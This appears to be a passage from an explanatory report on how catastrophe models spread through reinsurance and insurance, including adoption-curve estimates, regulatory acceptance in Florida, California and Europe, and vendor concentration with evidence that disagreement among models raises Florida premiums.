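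This took more work than buying reinsurance through a broker. Kozlowski and Mathewson found that insurers often recorded the billing address instead of the insured building's address, so a company with shops all over Florida might appear to have all of them at its head office. Insurers also needed staff who could prepare the data and understand the results. In Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position*, Justin Davies, an executive at an insurance services firm, said that insurers began properly creating modelling teams after Hurricane Andrew. By 2001, according to the Academy, insurers with large hurricane or earthquake exposures commonly used models to estimate their probable maximum loss.

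Insurers were also running models for the rating agencies by 1997. An actuary at a US reinsurer told Business Insurance anonymously that most insurers cared little about how the models worked and "just want something to show" the agencies. The agencies' requirements later became more exact. One agency told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that a secure rating required an insurer to withstand a 1-in-100-year hurricane or a 1-in-250-year earthquake (*Catastrophe Risk*, 2005). Claims Journal (2005) reported that November that A.M. Best, which already included modelled losses in its measure of an insurer's capital, would start specifying some model settings in 2006.

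Catastrophe bonds appeared in the mid-1990s. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who earn a high rate of interest but can lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A pension fund that buys one has no underwriters who know the Florida coast, so it depends on a modelled probability more than a reinsurer does. ISO's *Insurers Brace for 1999 Hurricane Season* (1999) estimated that investors had committed about $3bn to catastrophe bonds and similar products by mid-1999. The GAO counted $4.3bn of catastrophe bonds outstanding at the end of 2004, about 50% more than two years earlier, but still considered them a small niche in the reinsurance market. The ISO and GAO totals measure different things, so they cannot be used to calculate growth between 1999 and 2004.

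Using the models to set households' premiums required insurers to change much more. Walters and Morin (1996) explained in *Catastrophe Ratemaking Revisited* that a homeowner's policy had a single premium for fire, theft and wind, and that insurers had drawn their territories and building classes with fire and theft in mind. A brick house might get a discount because it resists fire, but a wooden one can be almost as safe in a hurricane if its roof and windows hold. Walters and Morin proposed a separate hurricane rate, with its own territories and with discounts for features such as shutters. They worked for a consulting firm that had built a catastrophe model, so they were recommending a method their employer sold.

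Insurers also needed regulators to accept the resulting prices. AIR Worldwide's *AIR's Hurricane Model Certified by the Florida Commission* announced the model's seventh consecutive yearly certification in about 2003, so the first was in about 1997. Four years later, the Academy reported that the models were widely adopted in rate-setting.

Setting regulatory capital, the money an insurer must hold to satisfy its supervisor, was the last use of the models to spread, at least in Europe. According to Insurance Business' *1999 storm cluster would trigger billions in losses today*, firms in 1999 often based their reinsurance limit on their largest ever loss from a single event. That changed under Solvency II, the European solvency rules that took effect in January 2016, more than 23 years after Hurricane Andrew. Reinsurers now manage their exposure to a modelled 1-in-200-year loss.

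### Three growth rates from very little data

Forecasters often describe the spread of a new tool with a logistic curve:

F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

F(t) is the share of firms using the tool at time t, t0 is the date when half of them use it, and k sets the speed of adoption. Growth in this model is proportional to both the share of firms that use the tool and the share that do not. It is therefore slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again near the end, which gives the curve its S shape.

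The easiest way to find k is from the odds, the number of users per non-user, because on a logistic curve the odds grow at the constant rate k. If we assume that 5% of reinsurers used models in 1992 and take Serakos's 80% for 2005 at face value, the odds rose from 1/19 to 4, a factor of 76, in 13 years. That gives k = ln(76)/13, or about 0.33 a year. Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/0.33, or about 13 years.

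The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, which include all the starting shares in the table and the 80% for 1997.

| Share in 1992 | Later share | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Implied share in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% in 2005 | 0.33 | About 13 | 22% |
| 20% | 80% in 2005 | 0.21 | About 21 | 42% |
| 5% | 80% in 1997 | 0.87 | About 5 | 80% |

We cannot work out the starting share from AIR's client count, because thirty clients would be 5% of 600 reinsurers or 20% of 150, and other vendors had clients as well. A low starting share is easier to defend if it counts only firms that used the models to make decisions, because Clark recalled that even her clients did not really believe the numbers before Hurricane Andrew.

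The last column provides a rough check. A share of only 22% in 1997 seems inconsistent with The Royal Gazette's statement that most reinsurers used one or two models. If the share rose from 5% to 50% by 1997, k would be 0.59 and the climb would take between 7 and 8 years. If few reinsurers used models in 1992, a climb of 5 to 10 years seems most likely for those that sold catastrophe cover. This estimate depends heavily on what trade journalists meant by "most" and "widely".

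On the 5-year curve, more than 99.9% of reinsurers would be using models by 2005, but Serakos's estimate is 80%. The simplest explanation is that the logistic formula above assumes every firm will eventually adopt, while some reinsurers never needed a catastrophe model. If the ceiling was 85% of the industry, going from 5% in 1992 to 80% in 2005 gives a k of 0.43, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 10 years instead of 13. If the ceiling was 80%, adoption may have finished years before Serakos gave the estimate.

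### How to add a shock such as Andrew

The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass developed to forecast sales of new products, adds a term to the logistic curve for outside influences such as a hurricane. Each year, a firm that has not yet adopted the tool does so with probability p + qF, where F is the share of firms already using it. Here p covers influences that do not depend on what other firms are doing, and qF covers imitation, which becomes stronger as F rises. The share grows at the rate (p + qF)(1 − F), and if p is zero the curve is logistic with k equal to q.

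A temporary rise in p can represent a shock such as a hurricane. Suppose that p is 0.01, q is 0.3 and 5% of firms use catastrophe models. Each remaining firm has a 2.5% chance of adopting in the next year, and the share of users rises to 7.4%. If a hurricane raises p to 0.21 for that year, the chance becomes 22.5% and the share rises to 26%. The following year p returns to 0.01, but the share grows by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 without the hurricane, because firms have more users to imitate.

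Real influences do not divide neatly between p and q. A rating agency that asks every insurer for modelled losses raises p. Competition among reinsurers works more like q, because a firm without a model may end up with contracts that better-informed rivals have refused. Charles Kline, the president of one of the new Bermuda reinsurers, told Fortune that firms that did not know what they were doing were quickly taken advantage of. Hurricane Andrew helped create the Bermuda reinsurers, so it may have raised both p and q.

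Shocks also reached different markets at different times. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2002) called the use of models "a matter of routine" and reported that demand in Europe had been strong since the windstorms Lothar and Martin struck in 1999, seven years after Hurricane Andrew. A single worldwide adoption curve would combine Europe's rise with the later part of America's.

The data are far too sparse to estimate p and q separately. Suppose again that the share was 5% in 1992 and 80% in 2005, with p and q constant. A model with no imitation (p = 0.12, q = 0) fits both points exactly, as do a model with only imitation (p = 0, q = 0.33) and a mixture of the two (p = 0.05, q = about 0.155). But the share in 1997 would have been 48% without imitation, 22% with only imitation and 37% with the mixture.

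A reliable count from 1997 could distinguish between these three, but only if the forecaster also knew the share in 1992, the ceiling and whether p had stayed constant. After a shock, p has presumably changed, and the size and duration of the change are two more unknowns. For example, the share of reinsurers using the models could have jumped from 5% to 40% within a year of Andrew, then followed a slow logistic curve, with a k of only 0.15, to reach 80% in 2005. The hurricane would then directly account for nearly half of the rise, yet a curve driven only by imitation, with no direct effect from the hurricane, could pass through the same start and end points.

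## How did regulators come to accept the models?

An American insurer generally had to persuade a state regulator to accept modelled losses as evidence before using them to set household premiums. Florida created a formal process for this in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. California did not allow insurers to use models to calculate overall wildfire rates until December 2024.

### A price that is hard to check

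Florida law requires home insurance rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate. An inadequate rate can leave the insurer unable to pay claims after a hurricane. But hurricanes are too rare for recent claims to show whether a rate is right.

Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a severe hurricane in some county at 2%, and a consumer group argues for 1%. Using the model's figure instead of the group's would roughly double the part of the premium that pays for such storms. The chance of thirty years without a severe hurricane is 55% (0.98³⁰) if the model is right and 74% (0.99³⁰) if the group is right. Thirty years without one would therefore favour the group's figure by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

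The regulator would want to know how the model arrives at 2%. But vendors treat their core assumptions as trade secrets. Florida's government normally has to open its records and meetings to the public, so a vendor that explained its formulas to officials there might also reveal them to competitors.

### Florida's commission

The Florida legislature created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to decide which models were good enough. The same law, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, endorsed the use of models in general by making it state policy to encourage "the most sophisticated actuarial methods".

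The commission has 12 unpaid members. They include actuaries, the state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director and university experts in fields such as meteorology, statistics and structural engineering. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Report of Activities* (2011) describes how they review a model:

1. The commission publishes standards in six groups, which cover general matters such as staff qualifications, then meteorology, building damage, actuarial methods, statistics and computing. For example, a vendor must compare modelled losses with the actual losses from past hurricanes.
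2. The vendor submits its documentation, much of which the public can read, including expected losses by zip code.
3. The commission lists any missing documents and any doubts about how the model works. If the vendor does not supply the documents in time, the review ends.
4. A team of outside specialists visits the vendor and examines the model. They sign confidentiality agreements, so they can see the trade secrets.
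5. The members discuss the trade secrets in a closed meeting. Under the 2011 rules, staff cleared the room of phones and laptops and shredded the members' notes before anyone left.
6. The members vote in public. A model that meets every standard receives a letter of acceptability, and a vendor whose model fails can appeal.

The closed meetings began after Florida exempted the models' trade secrets from its open-government laws in 2005. The commission reported that its members could then examine those secrets in much more depth. In its first ten years, it had relied more heavily on the specialists' account of what was inside the models it accepted.

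An insurer that uses an accepted model in a rate filing may not change the model, so it cannot raise the storm frequencies to justify the price it wants. It can still choose among the accepted models.

The letter also expires. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revised its standards every year until 2009 and has since done so every odd-numbered year, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). Insurers can use a model for 120 days after its acceptance expires. AIR's model, now owned by Verisk, was the only one to pass the first standards, in 1996, and has passed every set through 2023. A model from the consulting firm Tillinghast–Towers Perrin appears on the list for 1998 but on no later one, though the firm may have stopped submitting it. The standards adopted in October 2025 include one on vendors' use of artificial intelligence and another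 on AI-based software engineering.

This system needs a steady supply of experts. On 1 November 2025, five of the 12 seats were vacant, including those for a meteorologist and a statistician. Florida's chief financial officer is responsible for filling all five. The team of outside specialists still included people from both fields, but its members do not vote. The people best able to check a model have often helped to build one. Stuart Mathewson, one of the team's actuaries, had worked on Blanch's hurricane model in the 1980s.

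### What the letter certifies

The commission's legal task is to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable," but the law does not define either word. The commission calls a model accurate if it meets the standards for scientifically acceptable projections, and acknowledges that accuracy here cannot mean an exact match with known facts. It calls a model reliable if the model consistently produces statistically similar results.

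These definitions are sensible for something nobody can test directly, but they are weaker than what a homeowner might understand by "accurate". A model that overestimated losses by 20% could still pass if its assumptions were defensible and the historical record was too short to reveal the error. Accepted models often give conflicting estimates. Heitfield compared the seven models that had Florida's approval in 2021 and found that the lowest estimates for zip codes in the riskiest quarter were similar to the average estimates for the next quarter down. The vendors had largely the same data, so the differences came mainly from their methods and judgements.

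Even with the letter, Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation makes the final decision on rates and can question how an insurer applied the model. Each letter covers only one version of a model and routine updates to it. The letter is also not evidence that the insurer entered the right addresses or building materials.

Florida later gave its regulator a model of its own. Researchers at Florida International University developed the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, and the law on public models, *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, required it to be submitted to the commission by March 2007. The commission accepted it under the 2006 standards and holds it to the same tests as the private models. If an insurer's filing shows an average hurricane loss of $900 per home and the public model gives $650 for the same homes, the regulator can ask about the $250 difference, although the difference does not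 prove that the insurer's model is wrong.

### Disclosure, professional standards and capital rules

Few regulators copied Florida. Heitfield writes that other states may require insurers to disclose their use of models and follow supervisory standards, but typically do not certify or audit the models. One exception is Nevada, which had already approved Verisk's wildfire model when California finished its review, according to Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025).

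A state that relies on disclosure needs staff who know what to ask. The NAIC's handbook, first published in 2001, explained the models and suggested questions for regulators, but no state had to follow it, which partly explains why it went unused. The NAIC's 2024 draft primer was a more basic introduction. Publishing such advice costs much less than running a commission, but each state must still find its own experts and negotiate its own access to trade secrets.

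Another approach puts the responsibility on the actuary who prepares the filing. In 2000 the Actuarial Standards Board, which sets professional standards for American actuaries, adopted a standard on using models outside the actuary's own expertise. An actuary who uses a hurricane model does not have to be a meteorologist, but must have a basic understanding of the model, decide how far to rely on other experts, and determine that the model suits the task and has been appropriately validated. The board has since rewritten the standard to deal specifically with catastrophe models. This approach gives the regulator a named professional to question about the model. However, the insurer pays that professional, who may have no more access to the vendor's secrets than the regulator has.

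European supervisors came to accept the models through regulating insurers' capital rather than their prices. Under Solvency II, an insurer can calculate its required capital with a standard formula or apply to use its own internal model, which may include a vendor's catastrophe model. The supervisor has six months to decide on a complete application. The insurer must show that its managers use the model to run the business and that the insurer regularly validates the results. These requirements also apply to any part of the model that the insurer bought from someone else.

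This is almost the reverse of Florida's approach. Florida's commission examines the vendor's model once on behalf of every insurer, which avoids repeated work, and then forbids insurers to change it. A European supervisor examines how a particular insurer uses its model, and an insurer that could not explain where the vendor's model was weak would have a poor case for approval. European insurers therefore have more reason than Florida's to understand the models they buy.

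### Why California kept models out of wildfire rates

California voters approved Proposition 103 in 1988. It requires insurers to get the elected insurance commissioner's approval before changing rates, and lets consumer groups challenge the filings. The state's regulations then specified how insurers had to calculate expected losses. The California Department of Insurance's *Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking Workshop Draft Text of Regulation* (2024) shows the old rule and the proposed changes to it. Under the old rule, insurers had to start from their own historical losses and add an adjustment for catastrophes. For home insurance, the adjustment was an average of catastrophe losses over at least 20 years.

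If an insurer's only large wildfire in 20 years cost it $200m, it could include the average, $10m a year, in its rates. If another fire then cost $400m, the average would rise to $30m, even if the risk had not changed. Insurers objected that this method let them charge for a growing risk only after they had paid for it. But anyone could check the average with a calculator, unlike a modelled loss.

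The rule allowed more use of models than some accounts suggest. Insurers could already use wildfire models to charge some homes more than others, as Heitfield notes, as long as they did not use them to set the overall level of rates. The rule also made an exception for earthquakes, allowing insurers to use models to estimate losses from earthquakes and the fires they start. Damaging earthquakes are so rare that a 20-year average of losses would often be close to zero. The California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed insurer that opened in December 1996, used a commercial model to set its first rates.

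Wildfire losses in California rose sharply from about 2015. Insurers began to withdraw from the riskiest areas, and more homeowners had to use the FAIR Plan, an insurer of last resort that charges more for narrower cover. The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, wanted insurers to resume selling policies, and they wanted permission to set rates using catastrophe models and to include the cost of reinsurance.

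The bargain was part of Lara's Sustainable Insurance Strategy, launched in September 2023. The modelling regulation took effect on 13 December 2024 (California Department of Insurance, *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation*, 2024). *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 10 § 2644.4.5* lets the commissioner decide whether to allow models for other perils with little historical data.

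In return for using wildfire models, a California home insurer must commit to one of three options for coverage in high-risk areas, according to *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026). It can bring its market share in those areas to 85% of its statewide share, so a company that insures 10% of California's homes would need to insure 8.5% of those in high-risk areas. It can also increase its policies there by 5%, or grow by 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan. Florida's law attached no such condition to the use of hurricane models.

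### The wildfire models reviewed so far

California's review has a narrower purpose than Florida's. An official called the Model Advisor examines a model and specifies what information about it an insurer must include in a rate application. The public can apply to take part, but participants who see confidential material must keep it secret. On 1 August 2025, seven months after the department began accepting petitions, it announced that it had finished reviewing wildfire models from Verisk, Moody's (which now owns RMS) and Karen Clark & Company, Clark's current firm.

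A fourth model, from Cotality, did not pass California's review. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025), the rules require a model to use the best available science, including on measures that reduce fire risk. Cotality had released this version in 2022. Based on confidential answers from the company, the Model Advisor decided that she could not specify any set of information for the model.

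The letter ended the review without banning the model. An insurer may still submit a rate application that relies on it, but must then publicly give the commissioner all the information requested about the model. Few vendors are likely to agree to that, so the chance to keep information confidential is a strong reason to go through the review. Cotality submitted a newer version in November 2025. The California Department of Insurance's web page on the process, *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*, still listed it as under review in April 2026. The participants included an insurance agency and a neighbourhood fire-safety group.

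The state also plans to pay for a public wildfire model, which the department expects to be the first in the country. California could then compare other wildfire models against it, much as Florida has been able to do for hurricanes since about 2006.

### What insurers filed, and what consumer groups say

Insurers started to use the new rule soon after the first reviews. By March 2026, 12 companies had filed under it and the California Department of Insurance had approved eight of the filings, according to its *Natural Catastrophe Resiliency Study Information and Recommendations* (2026). In July the department's *Insurance surge expanding options for Californians in wildfire distressed areas* (2026) counted 11 groups of home insurers and two large commercial insurers that had committed to grow.

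A fact sheet from the California Department of Insurance (2026) reports that nine insurance groups had sought increases of 6.9% or less by May. Under Proposition 103, the commissioner must grant a request for a public hearing on a home insurance increase above 7%, so insurers often ask for just under 7%. An insurer whose model supported a 20% increase might still request 6.9%, in which case the hearing rule would determine the price even though the regulator had accepted the model's output as evidence.

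Consumer Watchdog (2024), an advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, opposed the regulation before it took effect. It argued that insurers would use "black box" models to raise rates for everyone in California, including people far from any wildfire risk. It also complained that insurers could raise rates immediately, while their coverage commitments would not begin for two years.

The department answers the first complaint by saying that its experts examine the models in a process open to the public. Consumer Watchdog itself took part in the review of Cotality's 2022 model. This only partly answers the complaint, because a participant can challenge an assumption during the review but cannot explain a confidential one to policyholders afterwards. On prices, Lara pointed out that insurers had been raising rates under the old rules without promising coverage in return. United Policyholders,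 another consumer group, was more open to the change. Its director told reporters that it was a solution "we are going to try".

The dispute over coverage has since turned to the number of new policies. Sumagaysay reports that Consumer Watchdog reviewed the filings and found that insurers had committed to only 12,189 new policies, while requesting or receiving $571m in rate increases. Five of the ten companies that had asked for increases had promised to sell more policies. The department called the analysis "incomplete and premature", but it had not published its own count of new policies.

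The rate increases come to about $47,000 per promised policy. That figure is high, but it is not a fair measure of the bargain, because the increases also pay for the risk of homes the companies already insure. Some insurers also say they already meet the 85% test, so they don't need to promise growth. Consumer Watchdog's actuary told Sumagaysay that the count was "not an exact science", since it covers promises and not sales. Even so, five companies out of ten is far from the general expansion the department's announcements suggest.

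The rule may not last in its present form. Jane Kim, who won the election for commissioner in November 2026, plans to review Lara's reforms, as Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*. She has proposed a compulsory public programme to cover wildfire. The programme would need the support of the legislature and the governor. Premiums would depend partly on each home's wildfire risk, so someone would still have to estimate that risk, probably with a model.

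### Why Florida took 8 years and California 37

The gap between the two states depends a good deal on the starting point. The table uses three: the first commercial catastrophe models in 1987, Hurricane Andrew, and a large disaster of the relevant kind in the same place.

| Use | Accepted from | Years since 1987 | Years since Andrew | Years since a local disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane rates, Florida | 1995 | 8 | 3 | 3 (Andrew, 1992) |
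| Earthquake rates, California's public insurer | 1996 | 9 | 4 | 3 (Northridge, 1994) |
| Insurers' capital, European Union | 2016 | 29 | 23 | No single disaster |
| Overall wildfire rates, California | 2024 | 37 | 32 | 7 (fires of 2017) |

The European figure is probably too high, because British insurers had been giving their regulator their own assessments of the capital they needed since about 2005. California's figure of 37 years is also misleading, because the models on sale in 1987 did not cover wildfire. The department wrote in 2025 that wildfire models had existed for more than 20 years, so their delay was a little over 20 years. A hurricane in Florida also gave Californians little reason to change how they priced fire insurance.

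The cases look much more alike in the last column, but that column partly depends on hindsight. Counting from the 1991 Oakland hills fire, which destroyed about 3,000 homes, would give 33 years instead of 7. Regulators may have had no suitable wildfire model to accept in 1991, but a forecaster at the time could not have known to count from a later fire instead.

Neither politics nor the difficulty of modelling wildfire fully explains California's delay. The state has an elected commissioner and well-organised consumer groups, but it accepted earthquake models in the 1990s. Every other state let insurers use wildfire models in their rates before California did, according to the department's statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Department of Insurance expands coverage for Californians who need it most*.

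The two together fit the evidence better. California had no usable alternative to a model for earthquakes, but for wildfire it had a 20-year average that the public could check and that usually kept rates lower. Groups in the state also had the legal right to defend that method, which became hard to defend only when insurers stopped selling policies. In Florida, Hurricane Andrew had discredited the old method in a single day, and the legislature wrote its preference for modern methods into law. But this explanation rests on only a few cases, and someone who had seen only the hurricane and earthquake cases would not have predicted the wildfire one.

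Almost all of the delay in both states came before the decision to allow the models, rather than during the technical work that followed. Florida's commission adopted its first standards for computer models on 3 June 1996, less than a year after the governor signed the law. California finished reviewing three wildfire models less than eight months after its regulation took effect.

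## Why did a few vendors come to supply the market, and what followed?

By the mid-1990s, the three main vendors of catastrophe models were AIR, RMS and EQECAT. AIR and RMS later won much more of the market than EQECAT. A model is expensive to build but cheap to copy, which favours vendors with many clients, and insurers, brokers and reinsurers find it easier to do business with each other if they use the same model. But an error in a widely used model affects many companies at once.

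### From several models to three vendors

Insurers had a wider choice at first. The broker Blanch had helped create CATALYST, and Florida accepted a hurricane model from Tillinghast–Towers Perrin in 1998, but neither became a lasting rival to AIR and RMS. The lasting rival was EQECAT, which the engineering consultancy EQE International and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter created in 1994, according to Guy Carpenter's *100 years*. AIR had also started with a broker's money, so brokers helped found two of the three main vendors.

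Howard Kunreuther, who studies risk at the Wharton School, first brought the three companies together in 1996 for a joint project. In about 2005 he told Knowledge at Wharton that they were "alone in systematically analyzing risk" with data from the best scientists and engineers. RMS had half the market for catastrophe modelling and services, according to a 1999 estimate by the research firm TowerGroup, cited in Insurance Journal.

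Larger companies bought all three.

| Vendor | Founded | Later owners | Name now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 1987 | ISO, May 2002 | Verisk |
| RMS | 1988 | Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT), January 1998; Moody's, September 2021 | Moody's |
| EQECAT | 1994 | ABS Group, by September 2000; CoreLogic, December 2013 | Cotality |

Three months before ISO bought AIR, an AIR executive described the firm to Insurance Journal as the only modelling company still in private hands. ISO supplied insurers with statistics and claims information, and later became part of Verisk. AIR took the Verisk name in 2022.

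Insurance Journal's *EQECAT Given Service Provider Award* (2000) identified EQECAT as a division of ABS.EQE. CoreLogic completed its purchase of EQECAT on 20 December 2013, according to Insurance Journal's *CoreLogic Acquires Catastrophe Modeling Firm Eqecat* (2013).

The sale prices suggest that RMS had become far larger than EQECAT. CoreLogic paid $20.5m for EQECAT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The big business of tracking home prices*. DMGT had agreed in 1998 to pay at most $210m for RMS, and received about £1.4bn for it in 2021, according to DMGT's *Completion of sale of RMS* (2021). That was about $2bn, or nearly 100 times the price of EQECAT. Moody's expected RMS to have revenue of about $320m in 2021, 13 times as much as in 1996.

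New vendors have entered the market since. Karen Clark started Karen Clark & Company in 2007, at first to advise insurers on using other companies' models, according to Insurance Journal's *Hurricane Modeling Pioneer Clark Forms Consulting Company* (2007). The company then built its own. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2021) accepted version 3.0 of the company's hurricane model in June 2021. Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 5.0 Certified by the Florida Commission* says that in 2025 the company was the first vendor to pass the latest standards. Impact Forecasting, owned by the broker Aon, also has an approved hurricane model.

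Approval does not necessarily bring many clients. AIR and RMS were still the most used models among Bermuda's larger insurers in 2024, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025). The Royal Gazette reports that many insurers there license two models, but only 13.3% used more than one to add up their exposure in 2024. An insurer may therefore pay for a second model but leave it out of its main calculation.

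### Why large vendors had an advantage

An RMS manager told Insurance Journal in 2002 that one catastrophe model took between six months and three years to build. RMS had about 50 models then and more than 400 by 2021. The cost of building and updating a model hardly depends on how many insurers use it. If a set of models costs $20m a year to maintain, a vendor with 300 clients can cover that by charging each about $67,000, while a vendor with 30 would have to charge about $667,000.

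Vendors also need insurers' claims data to test their damage estimates. For example, EQECAT checked its tornado and hail model against more than 20 years of claims from three major insurers (Freimarck, 2012, *Presentation on Catastrophe Modeling*). A vendor with many clients can ask more insurers for such data. When ISO bought AIR, Clark said ISO's "massive databases" would help AIR extend its technology to other disasters and types of insurance much faster than it could alone (ISO, 2002).

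The work needed to get models approved also favours large vendors. Florida's specialists spent four days at Karen Clark & Company in early 2023 and did another review in May, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2023). A vendor must prepare for such reviews whether it has ten clients or 300. But this work cannot be the main reason for concentration, because seven models had Florida's approval in 2021.

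Regulatory approval may be a bigger obstacle to using a second model. Dickie Whitaker, who runs the open modelling platform Oasis, said the cost of getting several models approved under Solvency II had discouraged insurers from using them (Cundy, *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*). The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, rejected the claim. Whitaker has an interest in the argument because Oasis benefits when insurers use more models.

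Software made switching harder too. Clark wrote in Carrier Management in 2014 that each vendor's model came with its own programs for entering data and reading results. An insurer that wanted a second model had to learn another set of programs.

### Why everyone wanted the same number

Suppose an insurer wants reinsurance for losses above $80m, and its model puts the chance of such a loss at 1% a year. If the reinsurer's model puts it at 2%, the reinsurer expects to pay about twice as often and wants a much higher price. The two sides then have to resolve their disagreement about hurricane risk before they can negotiate the reinsurer's profit. If they use the same model and data, they at least start from the same probability.

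*Calculating at the Frontier* (Bednarek, Jarzabkowski and Spee, 2015) draws on 382 interviews and observations in fifteen countries to study how reinsurers price deals. It found that standard vendor models helped coordinate underwriters scattered around the world. Brokers spread the models further. In 2002, most of the larger brokers rented RMS's models and ran them in-house.

Outside investors depend even more on a familiar model. Matt Fitzgerald of the broker Gallagher Re said in The Insurer's *Modelling the tail* that these investors were used to one or two vendor models that gave them "a definable something that they can essentially invest and trade on". A new vendor with a better model therefore finds it hard to win clients, because an insurer that adopts the model still has to persuade everyone else to trust the result.

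But reinsurers can trade without a common model. Bednarek and colleagues also studied deals for which no vendor model existed, because the data were too poor or the causes too complex. Underwriters who specialised in those risks used their own methods, then quoted the price as a percentage of the cover, like everyone else.

### In-house models and open platforms

Some reinsurers build their own models. RenaissanceRe had spent more than $20m on its models by 2002 and employed eight to ten people full-time to update them and build new ones. This spending was large for one reinsurer, not far below RMS's entire revenue for 1996.

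In Bermuda, 41.3% of individual insurers used an in-house model in 2024, the same share that Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine reports for 2020. Among insurance groups, the share rose from 31.6% in 2023 to 35.3% in 2024, judging by the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling Report 2023* (2024) and its successor. Those percentages match 6 of 19 groups and 6 of 17, so the share may have risen only because there were fewer groups.

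Insurers sometimes use an in-house model alongside vendors' models. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) described insurers that averaged the results of several vendor models and then added the results of their own. Guy Carpenter (2012) reported in a presentation that rating agencies were also becoming more willing to accept an insurer's own view of its risk.

Open platforms make it easier to try models from smaller vendors. According to *Catastrophe modellers embrace open platforms*, a group of insurers, reinsurers and modelling companies designed Oasis, which runs different vendors' models using a common format for data and results, and specialist firms were keen to join. Two vendors on Oasis have given away the tools they use to build their models.

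The large vendors also opened their software to other suppliers. AIR Worldwide (2014) announced that eight outside suppliers, including Britain's Met Office, would offer data or models through its Touchstone platform. This gave insurers more choice but kept them on AIR's software. In 2018 Simplitium, which sold a rival platform, still called AIR and RMS a "duopoly", according to Artemis' *Cat risk modelling “duopoly” limits re/insurance industry view of risk*.

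Florida's public hurricane model is another alternative to the private vendors, but it covers one kind of disaster in one state.

### How far seven models disagree about Florida

Heitfield compared the seven models approved in Florida in 2019 and 2021, using information that vendors must give the state. Each vendor reports a loss cost, the average annual loss per dollar of insured property, for every zip code. In 2021, the average of the seven estimates in the median zip code was about $2.95 per $1,000, or $885 a year for a house insured for $300,000.

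The study measures disagreement among the models by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the seven estimates divided by their average. Its median was 0.286 in 2021, so for a house with an average estimate of $885, the standard deviation would be about $253. The coefficient ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 across zip codes.

The models generally rank the same areas as riskier, but differ on how much riskier they are. A couple show losses rising steeply from north to south, while others show a smoother change. They also differ on how much safer inland areas are. Some vendors give less weight to old storms because the climate has changed. The seven also use different methods to estimate the wind at each house and the resulting damage, and make different economic assumptions when converting damage into insured losses.

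*The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* makes the stronger claim that modellers' preferences about outcomes influence the results, and describes the models as "politically stylized views" of a problem that science cannot solve precisely. Heitfield's comparison shows that judgement matters a great deal, but not that any vendor aimed for a particular answer.

Heitfield then tested whether homeowners pay more where the models disagree more. He used average premiums for 560 zip codes, home to 76% of Floridians, and controlled for the average modelled loss, house prices, incomes and population density. To account for any unmeasured differences between zip codes, he compared each one with itself in 2019 and 2021. Some vendors made major revisions to their models between those years, which changed how much the models disagreed about the same place.

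These changes within zip codes imply that 1% less disagreement goes with a premium 0.14% lower. Combining them with the differences between zip codes gives 0.26%. For the median zip code in 2021, the predicted premium was $3,268 a year, so 10% less disagreement would have saved:

- $3,268 × (1 − 0.9^0.142) = about $49, using only changes within zip codes
- $3,268 × (1 − 0.9^0.262) = about $89, using both kinds of comparison

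This is the source of Heitfield's estimate that a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from a comparison within zip codes, which removes any constant differences between places. It could still be wrong if something else, such as a local rise in lawsuits, coincided with the vendors' revisions. The data exclude zip codes with fewer than ten insurers, so the result may not hold in rural areas with little competition.

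### Fear of the worst model, or choice of the best one for a filing?

Heitfield offers two explanations. In one, the insurer is averse to ambiguity, meaning that it dislikes not knowing which model is right. If three models put a house's average annual loss at $700, $900 and $1,200, the insurer sets the price as if the answer were $1,200, even though its own best guess is $900. A survey that Heitfield cites provides some independent evidence for this. It found that actuaries recommended higher premiums when they had conflicting information about the chance of a loss.

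The other explanation is that insurers choose the model that best supports a rate filing. If the regulator allows a fixed markup over the modelled loss, an insurer that expects a loss of $900 can still file a model that estimates $1,200 and charge more. PropertyCasualty360 reported that insurers chose the result that best suited their purpose, whether buying reinsurance, pleasing a rating agency or convincing a regulator that prices had to rise. The same insurer might prefer a low estimate for the rating agency and a high one for the regulator.

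Heitfield's theory predicts what happens to premiums if the highest model estimate goes up, say from $1,200 to $1,400, while the insurer's best guess stays at $900.

| What limits the price | Insurer uses its best guess | Insurer is averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | No change | Premium rises |
| A markup over the regulator's own model | No change | No change |
| A markup over the model the insurer files | Premium rises | Premium rises |

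Heitfield treats price regulation as an effective limit throughout Florida, where the regulator considers both the public model and the models that insurers file. Both types of insurer would then behave the same way, so he cannot tell from his data how much each explanation contributes. He suggests comparing states with strict and loose regulation. If disagreement also raised premiums where regulators hardly limited them, aversion to ambiguity would be the more likely cause.

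If insurers are choosing convenient models, a regulator could require them to file a blend of several, but if they are averse to ambiguity, the main remedy is better science.

### Did concentration speed up adoption?

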